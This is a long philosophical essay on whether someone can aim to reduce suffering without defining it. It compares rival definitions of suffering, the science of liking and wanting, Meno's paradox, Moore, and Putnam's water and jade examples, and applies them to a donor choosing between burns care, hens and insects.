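# Reducing suffering without a definition of it, and deferring to what we would conclude later

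## The problem and the rival meanings of suffering

Reducing suffering is an aim of medicine, animal protection and much charitable giving, and a person can hold that aim without being able to say what suffering is. A donor with a large sum to spend on it could fund a burns unit, care for dying patients, a campaign to get laying hens out of battery cages, or research into how insects die on farms. She recognizes some suffering at once, but she does not know whether a heavily medicated patient still suffers, or whether a hen or a beetle does. More information about hens and beetles would only partly help, because she cannot say what she would be looking for.

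Can the goal of reducing suffering guide someone who does not yet have a definition of suffering? If a version of her with more knowledge and better judgement would eventually arrive at a definition, should she accept it as her own? An old claim holds that nobody can pursue what they cannot define. If that is true, the answer to the first question is no, but how strong the claim is depends on what defining a thing involves.

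### Three senses of "define"

Defining suffering can mean stating its necessary and sufficient conditions, which are conditions that every instance of suffering meets and nothing else does. Philosophers usually aim for this kind of definition, and it is the kind the donor lacks when she says she has no definition.

It can also mean fixing the word's reference, which is to settle what the word picks out, for instance by pointing at examples, without stating what they have in common. A parent who points to a child with a scalded hand and calls that suffering has done this, at least roughly. Philosophers sometimes do the same. Fulkerson and Cohen, in *The Agony of Reason*, start from examples such as a machinist who hits her thumb with a hammer, and say they have no analysis of the underlying state. They still reach a substantive conclusion, that a person who has decided to sit still for a painful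 injection must keep fighting the pain, whereas someone who has decided to spend the afternoon at the beach can simply stop attending to the reasons for staying at home.

Defining suffering can also mean giving a measure, a procedure that assigns amounts. Hospitals ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, which requires no list of conditions. But such a scale may track something other than what the donor cares about. *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* (Cassell, 1982) describes a patient who controlled the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine while she believed it was sciatica. When she learned that it came from a spreading cancer, she needed far more. We can't tell from the dose whether her pain had grown or only its meaning to her had changed.

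The donor roughly understands the word "suffering" from clear cases, which every serious account counts as suffering. One example is untreated burn pain in a person who begs for it to stop. The candidate definitions are the accounts that all count these clear cases as suffering but differ on other cases.

### Pain and suffering

People often use "pain" and "suffering" interchangeably. Pain has an official definition, which the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body of pain researchers, revised in 2020. IASP now defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. In its notes, IASP distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection and signalling of harmful stimuli, and asks others to respect a person's report of being in pain.

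Suffering is distinct from pain, since each can occur without the other. *Pain and Suffering* (Corns, 2024) gives the twinge from bumping an elbow on a door frame as an example of pain without suffering, and heartbreak and grief as examples of suffering that many people would hesitate to call pain. Cassell's clinical observations suggest that even severe pain can occur without suffering. Patients with kidney stones may writhe and yet, by their own account, not be suffering, because they know what the pain is. Patients with terminal cancer often stop suffering once a doctor has shown them that their pain can be controlled, and many then put up with the same pain without medicine to avoid the side effects.

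The border between pain and suffering depends on how much a writer includes in the word "pain". Swenson (2006), in *Pain and Value*, counts fear, the urge to flee and the pain's perceived meaning as parts of the pain itself, rejecting the common view that a pain is only a sensation. On this account, much of what Cassell calls suffering is a worse pain. Two charities that gave a patient the same relief could therefore report it differently, one as less pain and the other as less suffering.

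### Five candidate definitions

The simplest view is that suffering is felt unpleasantness. Jamie Mayerfeld, in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), takes suffering to be a state of feeling bad overall at a given moment. Philosophers who favour this kind of view disagree about whether unpleasantness is one distinctive feeling shared by all bad experiences, or a tone that experiences have, much as sounds have loudness. Brady, in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* (2025), dismisses both versions quickly. He argues that we find no single feeling when we introspect on the varied things people suffer, and that if "disagreeable" just means intense, the definition leaves out mild but genuine suffering. The argument from introspection is strong against the distinctive feeling but weaker against the tone, since a person can tell that a drill and a trumpet are both loud without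 hearing loudness by itself.

Brady himself defines suffering as an unpleasant state that its subject wants to end. More exactly, as he restates it in *Suffering as Experiential* (2022), a subject suffers if and only if she has (i) an unpleasant experience, made up of a sensation and a desire that the sensation not be occurring, and (ii) an occurrent desire that this unpleasant experience not be occurring. A desire is occurrent when it is moving her to act or drawing her attention. Most small everyday discomforts do not count as suffering, because people are not actively wishing them away.

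Corns objected that infants and animals can hardly have desires about their own desires, and doubted that her one-year-old had any such attitude to the sound of a lawnmower. Brady answers that the child doesn't have to think about these desires. The child only has to mind the noise, as one-year-olds plainly do. The reply works, but it means that very little is needed to count as minding, which brings the definition closer to felt unpleasantness.

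Cassell, a physician, defines suffering as severe distress at events that threaten the intactness of the person. He developed the idea from patients such as a 35-year-old sculptor with advanced breast cancer. She had severe pain, but she also suffered because her sculpting hand had weakened, because treatment had changed her appearance, and because she expected every day to be worse. The nausea of chemotherapy distressed her no more than the prospect of losing her hair. She described some features of her illness as painful or upsetting but not a source of suffering, and her doctors could not have known which these were without asking her. Cassell's idea of a person includes a past, a family, a culture, roles, a body and a sense of what lies ahead, as well as a mind. On this view, suffering always involves the future. Pain causes suffering when it is overwhelming, chronic or out of control,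 when its origin is unknown, or when its meaning is dire.

*What really is the nature of suffering?* (2020) makes the obvious objection that Cassell's theory depends on "distress" but never defines it. If distress is simply a very unpleasant feeling, Cassell has told us what causes the suffering of seriously ill people, but the suffering itself is still what the first candidate says it is.

Corns defines suffering as a significant disruption of one's agency, whether or not one feels it. An agent, in her sense, is an individual that is distinct from its environment and can act on it in accordance with norms concerning its own integrity. Humans are agents of many kinds at once (biological, social, familial, financial), and each kind of agency can fail because the person's capacities fail, the surroundings change, or the norms become impossible to meet. A person without drinkable water suffers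 as a biological agent, and an academic manager whose colleagues plot against him suffers as a manager even if he never learns of the plot. Corns accepts that suffering, so defined, is constant and unavoidable, and that it is sometimes good for the whole person.

Brady disputes her definition of suffering as whatever undermines agency. He objects that falling in love disrupts a person's sleep, appetite, work and friendships, but is far from suffering. She can point out that people speak of suffering a financial loss, which is not an experience. He replies that they also speak of a coastline suffering erosion, and a coastline has no agency. In 2025 Brady added an argument that he considers decisive. On her definition, nothing that promotes agency can be suffering. But the pain of an injury promotes agency by making people protect the damaged part, and remorse promotes it by driving them to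 make amends. Brady concludes that the definition is false, because both are plainly suffering.

The argument is less decisive than he believes. Pain in a sprained ankle stops someone from walking and protects the joint. Corns would call this an appropriate disruption of agency, Brady would call it agency working properly, and the facts about the ankle fit either description.

The broadest definition counts any aversive processing as suffering, meaning any process by which a creature registers something as harmful and moves to avoid it, whether or not it feels anything. Swenson sorts the usual explanations of why pain is bad into four families, which appeal to dislike, unpleasantness, the urge to flee and the representation of bodily damage. The broadest definition resembles the third family but doesn't require that anyone feel the urge. It is attractive because observers can see avoidance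 but not feeling. However, it includes cases that few people would call suffering. For example, the leg of a person with a severed spinal cord may pull back from a pinprick that the person doesn't feel.

### Where the definitions part

The burnt person who begs for relief is suffering on all five definitions. The feeling is dreadful, she wants it to end, she fears for herself, she can do nothing else, and her body is straining to get away from the source. These features occur together in ordinary severe suffering, so ordinary examples cannot show which of them matters. In four less ordinary cases, some of the features occur without the others.

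A patient on morphine says the pain is still there but he no longer minds it. An experienced meditator has a backache that she would call unpleasant but has trained herself not to want gone. A battery hen lives in a wire cage too small for it to stretch its wings or build a nest. An insect touches a hot surface and recoils.

| Does it suffer? | Patient on morphine | Meditator | Battery hen | Insect |
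|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt unpleasantness | Only if some unpleasantness remains | Yes, unless her calm outweighs the ache | Yes, if hens feel | Only if insects feel |
| A state its subject wants to end | No | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| Threat to the person's intactness | Not from this pain | No | No | No |
| Disrupted agency | Yes, if drug or illness stops him acting | No | Yes | Only if the injury disables it |
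| Any aversive processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Brady's definition, neither the patient nor the meditator suffers, but for different reasons. The patient has no desire that the sensation stop, so on Brady's account his experience is not unpleasant. The meditator's experience is unpleasant, but she has no active wish to be rid of it. On the felt-unpleasantness view that wish is irrelevant, so she suffers at least a little. The patient's case is also awkward for the IASP. If his experience has lost all its unpleasantness, it is not pain by the 2020 definition, yet the notes ask others to respect his report that it is. Corns does count such experiences as pain. She cites pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people recognize a pain but are not bothered by it, to show that pains do not always hurt.

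Her own definition implies that a patient too drowsy to read or talk with his family is suffering, however content he says he is, because his agency is badly disrupted. Many people would find that hard to accept. On Cassell's view, whether he suffers would depend on what else is on his mind, since the pain no longer threatens him but tomorrow's biopsy result might.

The definitions disagree most about the hen. Tyler Tate, whom Brady quotes, reads Cassell as requiring language, a sense of time and a vision of the future for suffering, which would exclude newborn children as well as hens. One could defend Cassell by limiting his definition to the adult patients he was writing about, but then it wouldn't help someone choosing whether to help hospitals or hens. On Corns's definition, the hen suffers whether or not it feels anything, because the cage prevents it from acting on its surroundings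 to keep itself whole.

Corns's definition covers very simple organisms, but it does not obviously include the insect. Recoiling from heat is a normal use of an insect's agency, so unless the burn leaves it unable to move or feed, nothing significant has been disrupted. On the aversive-processing definition, the recoil itself is suffering. Insects outnumber hens by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who accepted that definition might find that hospitals and hens made almost no difference to her calculations.

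### What neuroscience has settled

The donor would benefit if brain science could show which of these definitions to use. Affective neuroscience, the study of feeling and emotion in the brain, centers on valence, which is how good or bad a state feels. By the mid-2010s, researchers had divided valence into components but had not agreed on what it is.

*Dissecting Components of Reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) distinguishes three things that people conflate when they speak of reward: wanting, liking and learning. Wanting depends largely on a dopamine system. Liking, the pleasure itself, depends on opioids and related chemicals acting in a few small brain regions called hedonic hotspots. The right intervention can make an animal want something without liking it, or like it without learning from it. Pain similarly has a sensory part and an affective part, and each can change while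 the other stays the same, which fits what the morphine patient reports.

These separations count against the theories that valence is the brain's way of encoding value, or that it signals whether things are going better or worse than expected, because the systems that represent value and those that generate pleasure appear to be partly distinct. Researchers also could not say what property makes one brain region a pleasure centre and another a pain centre. Some hotspots produce aversion when the animal is sated or under threat, and rats with damage to one hotspot, the ventral pallidum, react with dislike to things they would normally enjoy. The evidence on insects was not much help either. Opioids may play a similar part in liking across very different animals, including insects, but dopamine in insects may go with aversion rather than reward.

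Some scientists doubted that more data would be enough. Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), argued that our emotion words may group together processes that share no causal structure. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2016), applied standard neuroscientific methods, such as disabling parts and watching what fails, to a computer chip that engineers fully understand. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

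All of that work is now at least a decade old, but more recent writing on suffering gives no sign that the matter has been settled. In 2025 Brady judged the arguments from everyday language, from infants and animals, and from patients in vegetative states to be inconclusive. The neuroscience he considers is a 2007 claim by Jaak Panksepp and colleagues that vegetative patients may have raw emotional feelings without reflective awareness of them, which he also treats as disputed. *Suffering as Narrative Imprisonment* (2026) proposes yet another definition, that people suffer by being trapped in the stories they tell about themselves, and holds that helping them means helping them revise those stories. This recent writing is only indirect evidence about the neuroscience, since philosophers can be slow to take up laboratory results.

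Still, the science has not failed. Researchers have discovered that liking and wanting can occur separately, which suggests that felt unpleasantness and the desire for it to stop may both be real and may not always occur together. The donor could learn from further experiments how often one occurs without the other, but not which of the two she set out to reduce.

### Uncertainty about values

That last kind of ignorance is value-uncertainty, which means not knowing what one's values are or what they imply. It differs from uncertainty about facts, such as how many hens a campaign would free from cages, whether a hospital would spend the donor's money well, or how an insect's nerves respond to heat. The donor could investigate any of these questions without changing her values.

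The donor can tell which kind of question she faces by imagining that every factual question about a case has been answered and asking whether she would still hesitate. She would still hesitate over the meditator, because the description already says that the ache is unpleasant and that the woman does not want it gone. Even a complete scan of the woman's brain would not settle whether an unpleasant feeling that nobody minds is among the things the donor wants less of in the world. The hen campaign's chances of success are purely a matter of fact. The insect raises both a very hard factual question, whether it feels anything, and a question about the donor's values, whether its recoil would matter if it felt nothing.

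Value-uncertainty is also separate from uncertainty about what the word "suffer" means. If she read in a dictionary that "suffer" applies to agents who feel nothing, or even to coastlines, she would learn something about the word but gain no new reason to spend money on coastlines. She could be certain how to use the word and still be unsure what to fund. In some cases there may be no answer for her to find, because her current concern for suffering is not defined well enough to settle whether it covers the meditator's ache or the insect's recoil.

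## Whether a goal needs a definition

A sceptic could argue from the donor's situation that she has no goal she can act on:

1. To pursue a goal, one must be able to tell what advances it.
2. To tell what advances a goal, one must be able to define it.
3. We cannot define suffering.
4. Therefore we cannot pursue the reduction of suffering.

The conclusion is hard to believe, because anaesthetists reduce suffering every day and few of them could define it. So at least one premise is probably false, but the example doesn't show which. The donor also needs to know which cases the premise is false in, since it might be false for suffering from burns but still hold for whether beetles suffer.

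Premise 1 is too strong if it means that someone pursuing a goal must be able to tell whether each of her actions helps. Doctors pursue a patient's recovery while unsure whether a new drug is working. People who know nothing about engines get their cars repaired by finding someone who does. But suppose a woman could never find out, even by asking others, whether anything she did increased or reduced suffering. Her donations would be random with respect to suffering, and it would be odd to say that she was pursuing its reduction. Pursuing a goal requires being right more often than chance about whether at least some of one's actions help.

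Premise 3 is false if defining suffering means fixing what the word refers to, since anyone can do that by pointing at examples. The sceptic therefore has to use "define" throughout to mean "give necessary and sufficient conditions", and "cannot" to mean "cannot yet". Premise 2 then becomes the claim that nobody can tell what reduces suffering without knowing those conditions.

### Meno's paradox

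The oldest version of this worry is in Plato's *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates says he does not know what virtue is and proposes that he and Meno look for it together. At 80d–e, Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people can search neither for what they know, because they already have it, nor for what they don't know, because they don't know what to search for.

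The dilemma leaves out partial knowledge. A detective who knows that the thief was tall and left-handed does not know who the thief is, but she can rule people out. Similarly, the donor knows a good deal about suffering without having a definition of it.

Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to be reminded. To illustrate, he asks an uneducated slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy doubles the side and sees that the new square is four times as large. He then tries one and a half times the side, which is also too large, and Socrates leads him to the right answer, a square built on the diagonal. Few readers now accept the claim about the soul, but the boy's progress doesn't depend on it. He could tell that two answers were wrong before he could give the right one.

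Later in the dialogue, Socrates gives an example that bears on premise 1. A man who has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa, but has never travelled it, will guide people there as well as a man who knows the way. Socrates adds that correct opinions are worth less than knowledge because they tend to slip away until the person works out why they are true. The donor is unlikely to lose her belief that burns patients suffer, but her belief about hens may change with what she reads.

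### Socrates' demand for definitions

Socrates also claims in the *Meno* that someone who does not know what virtue is cannot know whether it can be taught. He compares this with trying to say whether Meno is handsome or rich without knowing who Meno is. The comparison supports premise 2 less than it seems to, because a person has to see Meno or hear about him to find out whether he is handsome, but does not have to define him.

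In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2004) sets out the two assumptions Geach attributed to Socrates. The first is that anybody who knows they are applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it. The second is that examples don't help anyone arrive at the term's meaning. The second follows from the first, because without a criterion nobody could be sure that the examples were genuine. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use to express them. Two people can agree on examples and look for a criterion, or agree on a criterion and check examples against it. Geach thought their discussion would be futile only if they agreed on neither.

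Several scholars think Socrates demanded less than this. In the *Laches*, he accepts that soldiers who hold their place in the line are courageous, and asks what they have in common with other kinds of courageous people. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith take him to mean that a person must know the definition of beauty, for example, before they can judge in general which things are beautiful. A person could then know some instances without a definition, and would need one only for expertise or for disputed cases. In the *Euthyphro*, for instance, it is unclear whether Euthyphro's father acted impiously when he let a labourer who had killed a slave die in a ditch.

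Wolfsdorf rejects this milder reading. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates says that a questioner attacked him for calling parts of speeches beautiful when he could not say what beauty was. Wolfsdorf identifies the questioner as Socrates himself. Nothing in the text suggests that the speeches were hard cases. Wolfsdorf also counts twenty-five proposed definitions in six early dialogues, and finds only one place, in the *Laches*, where Socrates gathers examples to see what they share. Elsewhere Socrates mostly uses examples to refute definitions. This evidence favours Geach's reading of Plato, although scholars still disagree. For the donor, the milder demand is the more serious one, whoever held it, because under it she can be sure about the burns patient but cannot judge the hen.

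Wolfsdorf also explains why Socrates wanted definitions in ethics but not for everyday matters such as whether it is raining. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates observes that people who disagree about numbers, sizes or weights can count, measure or weigh. People who disagree about right and wrong have no such procedure, so he wanted a definition to serve as the standard. If that was the reason, we need a definition only where we disagree and have no other way to settle the matter. People seldom disagree about whether a burns patient is suffering, and they can ask him if they do. They disagree more often about whether hens are suffering, and they can't settle that by asking.

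Prior (1998) defends even the strong demand in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*. He argues that for Plato, knowing something includes being able to explain it. In this sense, nobody knows that an alleged example of courage is genuine until they have a general account of courage, but they can still use alleged examples to look for that account.

Prior's distinction shows that "tell" is ambiguous in the sceptical argument. If it means to know in Plato's demanding sense, premise 2 is plausible but premise 1 is false, because the man with a correct opinion still gets to Larissa. If it means to judge correctly, premise 1 is true in its modest form, but premise 2 is false, because people judge correctly that burns patients suffer and that morphine helps them. So for clear cases, no single meaning of "tell" makes both premises true, as the argument requires.

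Wolfsdorf thinks part of Geach's challenge survives. A scientist can find out what a set of samples has in common only if most of them are genuine, and Socrates never shows that his starting points are true. The donor has more reason to trust her examples, because she has suffered herself and the burns patient describes something she remembers.

Her judgement about him is also more certain than any definition of suffering. Suppose someone defines suffering as what happens when an intelligent and empathetic being does not get what it wants. It follows that a psychopath with a burnt hand is not suffering, and almost anyone who noticed this would reject the definition.

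### Indefinable and merely undefined

G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), held that nobody can define "good" but that people still know what it means. We can define a horse by describing its parts and how they fit together. Moore thought that good has no parts to describe, and he compared it to yellow. A physicist can describe the light that makes us see yellow, but that is not what we mean by the word, and the description would not teach the word's meaning to someone who had never seen the colour.

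Moore's main argument was that any proposed definition of "good" leaves a sensible question open. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be the same as asking whether pleasure is pleasant, yet people can seriously wonder about the first. The argument is weaker than he believed, since people once seriously wondered whether water was H2O, and it is. Still, if Moore was right about even one property, premise 2 is false as a general rule. The premise is doubtful even if he was wrong, because if we had to define every word before we could apply it, we would also have to define the words in each definition, and we could never start. Brady's definition of suffering, for example, helps only someone who can already apply "unpleasant" and "desire".

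Suffering may be a property that nobody can define, like yellow, or one that nobody has defined yet. If it is like yellow, the donor needs no definition, because a definition couldn't supply anything she is missing. If it is more like a horse, which can be defined, a definition would give her something she lacks, and she may resemble a child who recognizes horses in the field but also calls a cow a horse.

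Suffering is simple in Moore's sense under only one of the five candidate definitions, the version of felt unpleasantness on which unpleasantness is one distinctive feeling. Brady denies that there is any such feeling, so the donor would have to show that there is before she could use Moore's argument to avoid defining suffering. Even then, she would recognize the feeling by having it, as she recognizes yellow by seeing it, and she cannot have the hen's feelings.

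Moore separated the question of what "good" means from the question of which things are good, and hoped his book would help answer the second. The donor's practical question of which creatures suffer, and when, resembles that second one.

### Defining by example

Another reason to do without an analysis for now applies whether or not suffering is simple. Schwitzgebel gives it in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), which discusses consciousness in the sense that there is something it is like to have an experience. He believes this concept is simple, but adds that even if it could one day be broken into parts, a definition that did so now would beg the question against researchers who reject that breakdown. Definitions by causal role have the same problem, since researchers dispute what consciousness does. Synonyms such as "qualia" are no clearer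 than the word they replace.

Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by example, as the most obvious thing that his positive examples have and his negative examples lack. The positive examples include seeing text on a page, imagining the tune of "Happy Birthday", feeling sudden fear after a near-accident, and dreaming of a monster. The negative examples include fingernail growth, the absorption of fat in the gut, and one's readiness, before anyone asks, to give "twenty-four" as the answer to six times four. He was replying to Keith Frankish, who argues that consciousness as philosophers usually conceive it does not exist. Frankish still accepted that Schwitzgebel had described something they could both try to explain.

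The method works only if the positive and negative examples are varied and uncontroversial, and if there is one obvious category that the audience will arrive at. Schwitzgebel imagines teaching his eight-year-old daughter what a rectangle is by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, all in blue pen. She could conclude that only blue figures, or only figures on the left, are rectangles, but he can rely on her not to. The positive examples must also really have something important in common, because otherwise there would be no single feature for the word to name.

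Clear positive examples of suffering are easy to find, such as an untreated burn, the panic of someone who cannot breathe, or a parent's grief in the days after a child's death. Useful negative examples are harder to find. A pleasant lunch and a stone rolling downhill clearly aren't suffering, but excluding them barely narrows the concept. Excluding surgery under general anaesthesia would narrow it much more, and most people would say that a fully unconscious patient is not suffering. But on Corns's definition he may well be, since he can't act at all. Using an example that narrows the concept enough to be useful is therefore likely to favour some candidate definitions over others.

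The requirement of one obvious category is harder to meet. The burn, the panic and the grief fit two obvious categories: states that feel bad and states that their subject wants to end. Schwitzgebel faces a similar problem with consciousness. It is disputed whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes or only when they attend to them, and whether a snail feels a touch on its eyestalk. He leaves such cases off both lists and says that, if two concepts fit the examples, he means the one that leaves the dispute open. This helps researchers, because a definition should not settle in advance what research is supposed to find out. But a concept that deliberately leaves open whether insects suffer will not help the donor decide whether to pay for research on them.

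Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of animals and possible machines, points out in *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, that the negative examples might themselves be wrong. The processes in a human brain that release hormones could be about as sentient as a snail, so anyone who wonders about snails should wonder about hormone release too. Tomasik also disagrees with one of Schwitzgebel's simpler illustrations, which lists pictures among the things that are not furniture. He thinks a framed picture probably is furniture.

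Disagreement over a picture does little harm, because both men could furnish a room. Tomasik's objection about generalizing is more serious. Nearly all of Schwitzgebel's examples are human. Tomasik compares this to training a program to sort pictures of deciduous and evergreen trees, then showing it a dandelion. The program might classify the dandelion as deciduous because of its leaves, but the answer would deserve little trust. The donor's clear cases are also human, but two of the four projects she is considering concern hens and insects.

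### Electricity, life and justice

Mike Johnson, of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies what makes experiences feel good or bad, thinks a goal needs firmer support than examples. He debated the point with Tomasik, a co-founder of the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with preventing extreme suffering in the future. Johnson argued that people cannot treat the definition of suffering as a matter of choice and also ask others to reduce it. If they say something is bad and should be reduced, they imply that it is real, and Johnson thinks real things have correct definitions. He said that if people had let everyone define electricity as they liked, they could never have built a transistor, because transistors depend on quantum theory's account of electricity.

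The history of electricity only partly supports him. Benjamin Franklin's lightning rods protected buildings in the 1750s, and telegraph operators sent messages across the Atlantic in the 1860s, before physicists identified the electron in 1897. Engineers worked from sparks, shocks and the movements of a compass needle. But they needed quantum theory to design the transistor, because they couldn't infer from those effects how electrons behave in a semiconductor. Similarly, we can treat burns without a definition of suffering, but deciding what to do about insects is more like designing a transistor.

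If engineers build a transistor on a false theory, they find out when it fails. The donor gets no such feedback if she spends her money on insects because of a false definition of suffering.

Johnson also imagined campaigning against "blegblarg", a made-up word, while telling everyone to use their own judgement about what it was. Such a campaign would obviously fail. But suffering has many agreed examples, whereas blegblarg has neither agreed examples nor a definition, which is the one situation Geach considered hopeless. A thing can also be real without a sharp definition. There are poor people to help even though no exact income separates them from everyone else.

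Tomasik replied that "life" has a fuzzy boundary and that biologists manage without a sharper one. This is true, but biologists' work rarely depends on where the boundary is. They argue about whether viruses are alive, but a vaccine works just as well either way. The donor, however, might redirect all her money if she decided that insects suffer.

His other example, justice, is closer to her situation, because people use the word to decide what to fight for. Someone who sees a court convict an innocent man can object without a theory of justice. Tomasik makes the same comparison for consciousness in his Reducing Suffering essay. Once people settle on a definition of justice, they can investigate how just a society is, but they also disagree about which definition to use. The donor's uncertainty about the meditator is similar, since no brain scan would remove it. Agreed examples also do little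 to settle other cases. People on both sides of an argument about inheritance tax appeal to justice, and the innocent man's case doesn't help either side.

Tomasik also observed that people campaign against obscenity without a precise definition of it. This shows that a vague aim can motivate people, but not that it guides them well. Many people think that campaigns against obscenity have often targeted the wrong things.

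Johnson then pressed Tomasik on unfamiliar cases. Nobody thinks that protons oppress electrons, he argued, because "oppress" loses its meaning when applied to particles, yet Tomasik was willing to ask whether very simple physical processes contain suffering. Tomasik agreed that most of the word's meaning is lost there, but asked whether enough remains to engage our sympathies a little. Johnson had the stronger argument. Our sympathies may respond to a simple process, but it is too unlike the clear cases of suffering for us to judge from them whether the response is appropriate.

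Johnson's proposed remedy, a precise definition, would not be enough by itself either, because a definition guides a person only if she can apply it more easily than the word it replaces. For the purposes of his essay, Tomasik defines a conscious emotion as a physical operation that he cares about morally. That definition covers every case, but it can't help him decide whether to care about an insect.

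### Where the examples give out

The donor can be confident that a burns unit reduces suffering, because its patients are among her clear cases. She can be nearly as confident about the care of dying patients when it relieves pain they beg to be rid of. If it keeps them drowsy instead, she can't tell from her clear cases whether they are still suffering.

The less an animal resembles a person, the less confident the donor should be that it can feel. Tomasik recalls that, before he studied consciousness closely, he was about 95% sure that other people could feel pain. He was about 90% sure that cats could, because they share our ancestry and have similar nerves and behaviour, and about 70% sure that fish could. He put insects lower still. These were guesses, but this is a sensible way to reason from examples without a definition. The donor can use it to estimate how likely it is that hens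 feel anything, but she can't use it to decide whether feeling is what a hen must share with a burns patient to count as suffering. An insect recoils from heat as the patient does, but she can check few other similarities between them.

Premise 2 is therefore false for the burns patient, nearly true for the insect, and somewhere in between for the hen. The donor can judge clear cases correctly without a definition, but in contested cases she needs either a definition or some other way to decide which resemblances count.

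The donor can't avoid the difficulty by supporting only the clear cases. A nurse on a burns ward rarely has to compare her patients' suffering with that of hens, but the donor has a limited sum, and whatever she gives to the ward can't go to the hen campaign. Her examples show that the ward would reduce suffering, but not that it would reduce more suffering than the campaign would, which depends on how much the hens suffer, if they suffer at all.

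## Whether there is one definition to be found

The donor lacks a definition that would tell her whether hens and insects suffer, and there may not be one for her to find. The definition is unknown if her examples and the facts about the world already determine what suffering is, but she hasn't worked it out yet. The number of beetles alive today is unknown in this way, because there is a correct number even though nobody knows it. The definition is unsettled if her examples and the facts leave more than one answer open. For example, a man's will might leave his books to his niece and everything else to his nephew, when he owned hundreds of audiobooks and never thought about whether they were books. A court can decide who gets them, but nobody can discover what he intended, because he had no intention about them.

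This difference determines what the donor could gain from years of thought. If the definition is unknown, she could discover it, and a wiser version of herself would be more likely to get it right. If it is unsettled, the wiser version could only adopt one, and another equally wise version might adopt a different one without being wrong.

### Water and jade

People can refer to a thing for centuries without knowing its nature. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, took water as his main example. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which tastes like water and quenches thirst, has a different chemical formula, shortened to XYZ. In 1750, an English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they drank. Yet Putnam holds that the man on Earth was referring to H2O and his double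 to XYZ. If the man on Earth had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, even though chemists could not have shown this until about fifty years later.

On Putnam's account, someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means by "water" whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and scientists may need a long time to find out what makes two liquids the same. Schwitzgebel defined consciousness by example in the same way. Such a definition can fail. If the glass contained gin, the speaker would withdraw the definition, because he was assuming that the sample was the same stuff as most of what other people call water.

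The word "jade", by contrast, turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Putnam notes that they differ chemically but have the same texture. Most jade on the market is nephrite, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *JADE (JADEITE, NEPHRITE)*, while the emerald-green "imperial jade" is the rarer jadeite. Chemists could distinguish the two minerals, but their findings did not settle which one buyers should want.

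Putnam also allowed that a word's samples might have no hidden nature in common. Tuberculosis has a single cause, but the clear cases of some other diseases share only a cluster of symptoms, and in 1975 doctors were still arguing about which kind multiple sclerosis was. He thought that if a word's samples have too many different hidden structures, what the word covers depends on their surface features.

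These examples leave some room for choice even about water. Putnam says that which properties are important depends on our interests, so a person might call XYZ water if she only wanted something to drink. *Externalism without Essentialism* goes further, arguing that Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth needs the claim that kinds have essences, which actual scientific classification does not support. So a hidden nature can settle a question for the donor only if she wants cases to be alike in that respect.

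Suppose suffering is like water, and investigators find one process behind burns, panic and grief. The donor should look for that process in hens and insects, and trust the result even if it surprises her. She should be ready to drop an odd example that lacks it, as the speaker would drop the gin. But if grieving parents lacked the process, she would be right to conclude that the investigators had found the wrong thing, because grief is one of her clear cases.

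Suffering may be like jade, a name that covers two different minerals. The unpleasant feeling and the desire for it to stop would then be separate things that usually occur together, and the experiments that separated liking from wanting make this a serious possibility. In that case, someone comparing charities should ask which of the two she wants to reduce rather than which is really suffering. If she wants to reduce both, she should record them separately, so that a charity that relieves one does not get credit for relieving the other. If instead the clear cases of suffering share only a cluster of features, she can judge a new case by how many of them it has, but she shouldn't expect a sharp line between creatures that suffer and creatures that don't.

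### Knowing suffering by feeling it

Some philosophers think the donor already knows the nature of suffering because she has felt it. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), holds that being intrinsically bad, meaning bad apart from any effects, is the same thing as having the felt quality of badness. On this view, a scientist listing every quality in human experience would describe the colours, sounds and smells, and then reach a quality he could describe only as bad. Rawlette concludes that we observe some moral facts directly whenever we are in pain.

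Her view fits a difference between suffering and water that Saul Kripke pointed out in *Naming and Necessity*. A liquid could look and taste like water without being water, but nothing could feel exactly like pain without being pain. If suffering has a single nature of this sort, it isn't hidden, so the donor doesn't have to wait for anyone to discover it.

Moore argued that we can always sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses, and that people who ask this may be wondering about a pleasure's effects. She argues that nobody could sensibly call unpleasant feelings intrinsically good in every way, and that anyone who did would have to be talking about a different feeling.

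This isn't enough to establish her claim. It would be incoherent to say that the meditator's backache is good in every way, but it isn't obviously incoherent to say that an unpleasant feeling nobody minds is neither good nor bad. Nor is it incoherent to say that a man is worse off because his friends secretly despise him, even if he never feels any worse. Many people deny this, but they understand the claim. It should strike them as a contradiction if "intrinsically bad" simply meant "feels bad".

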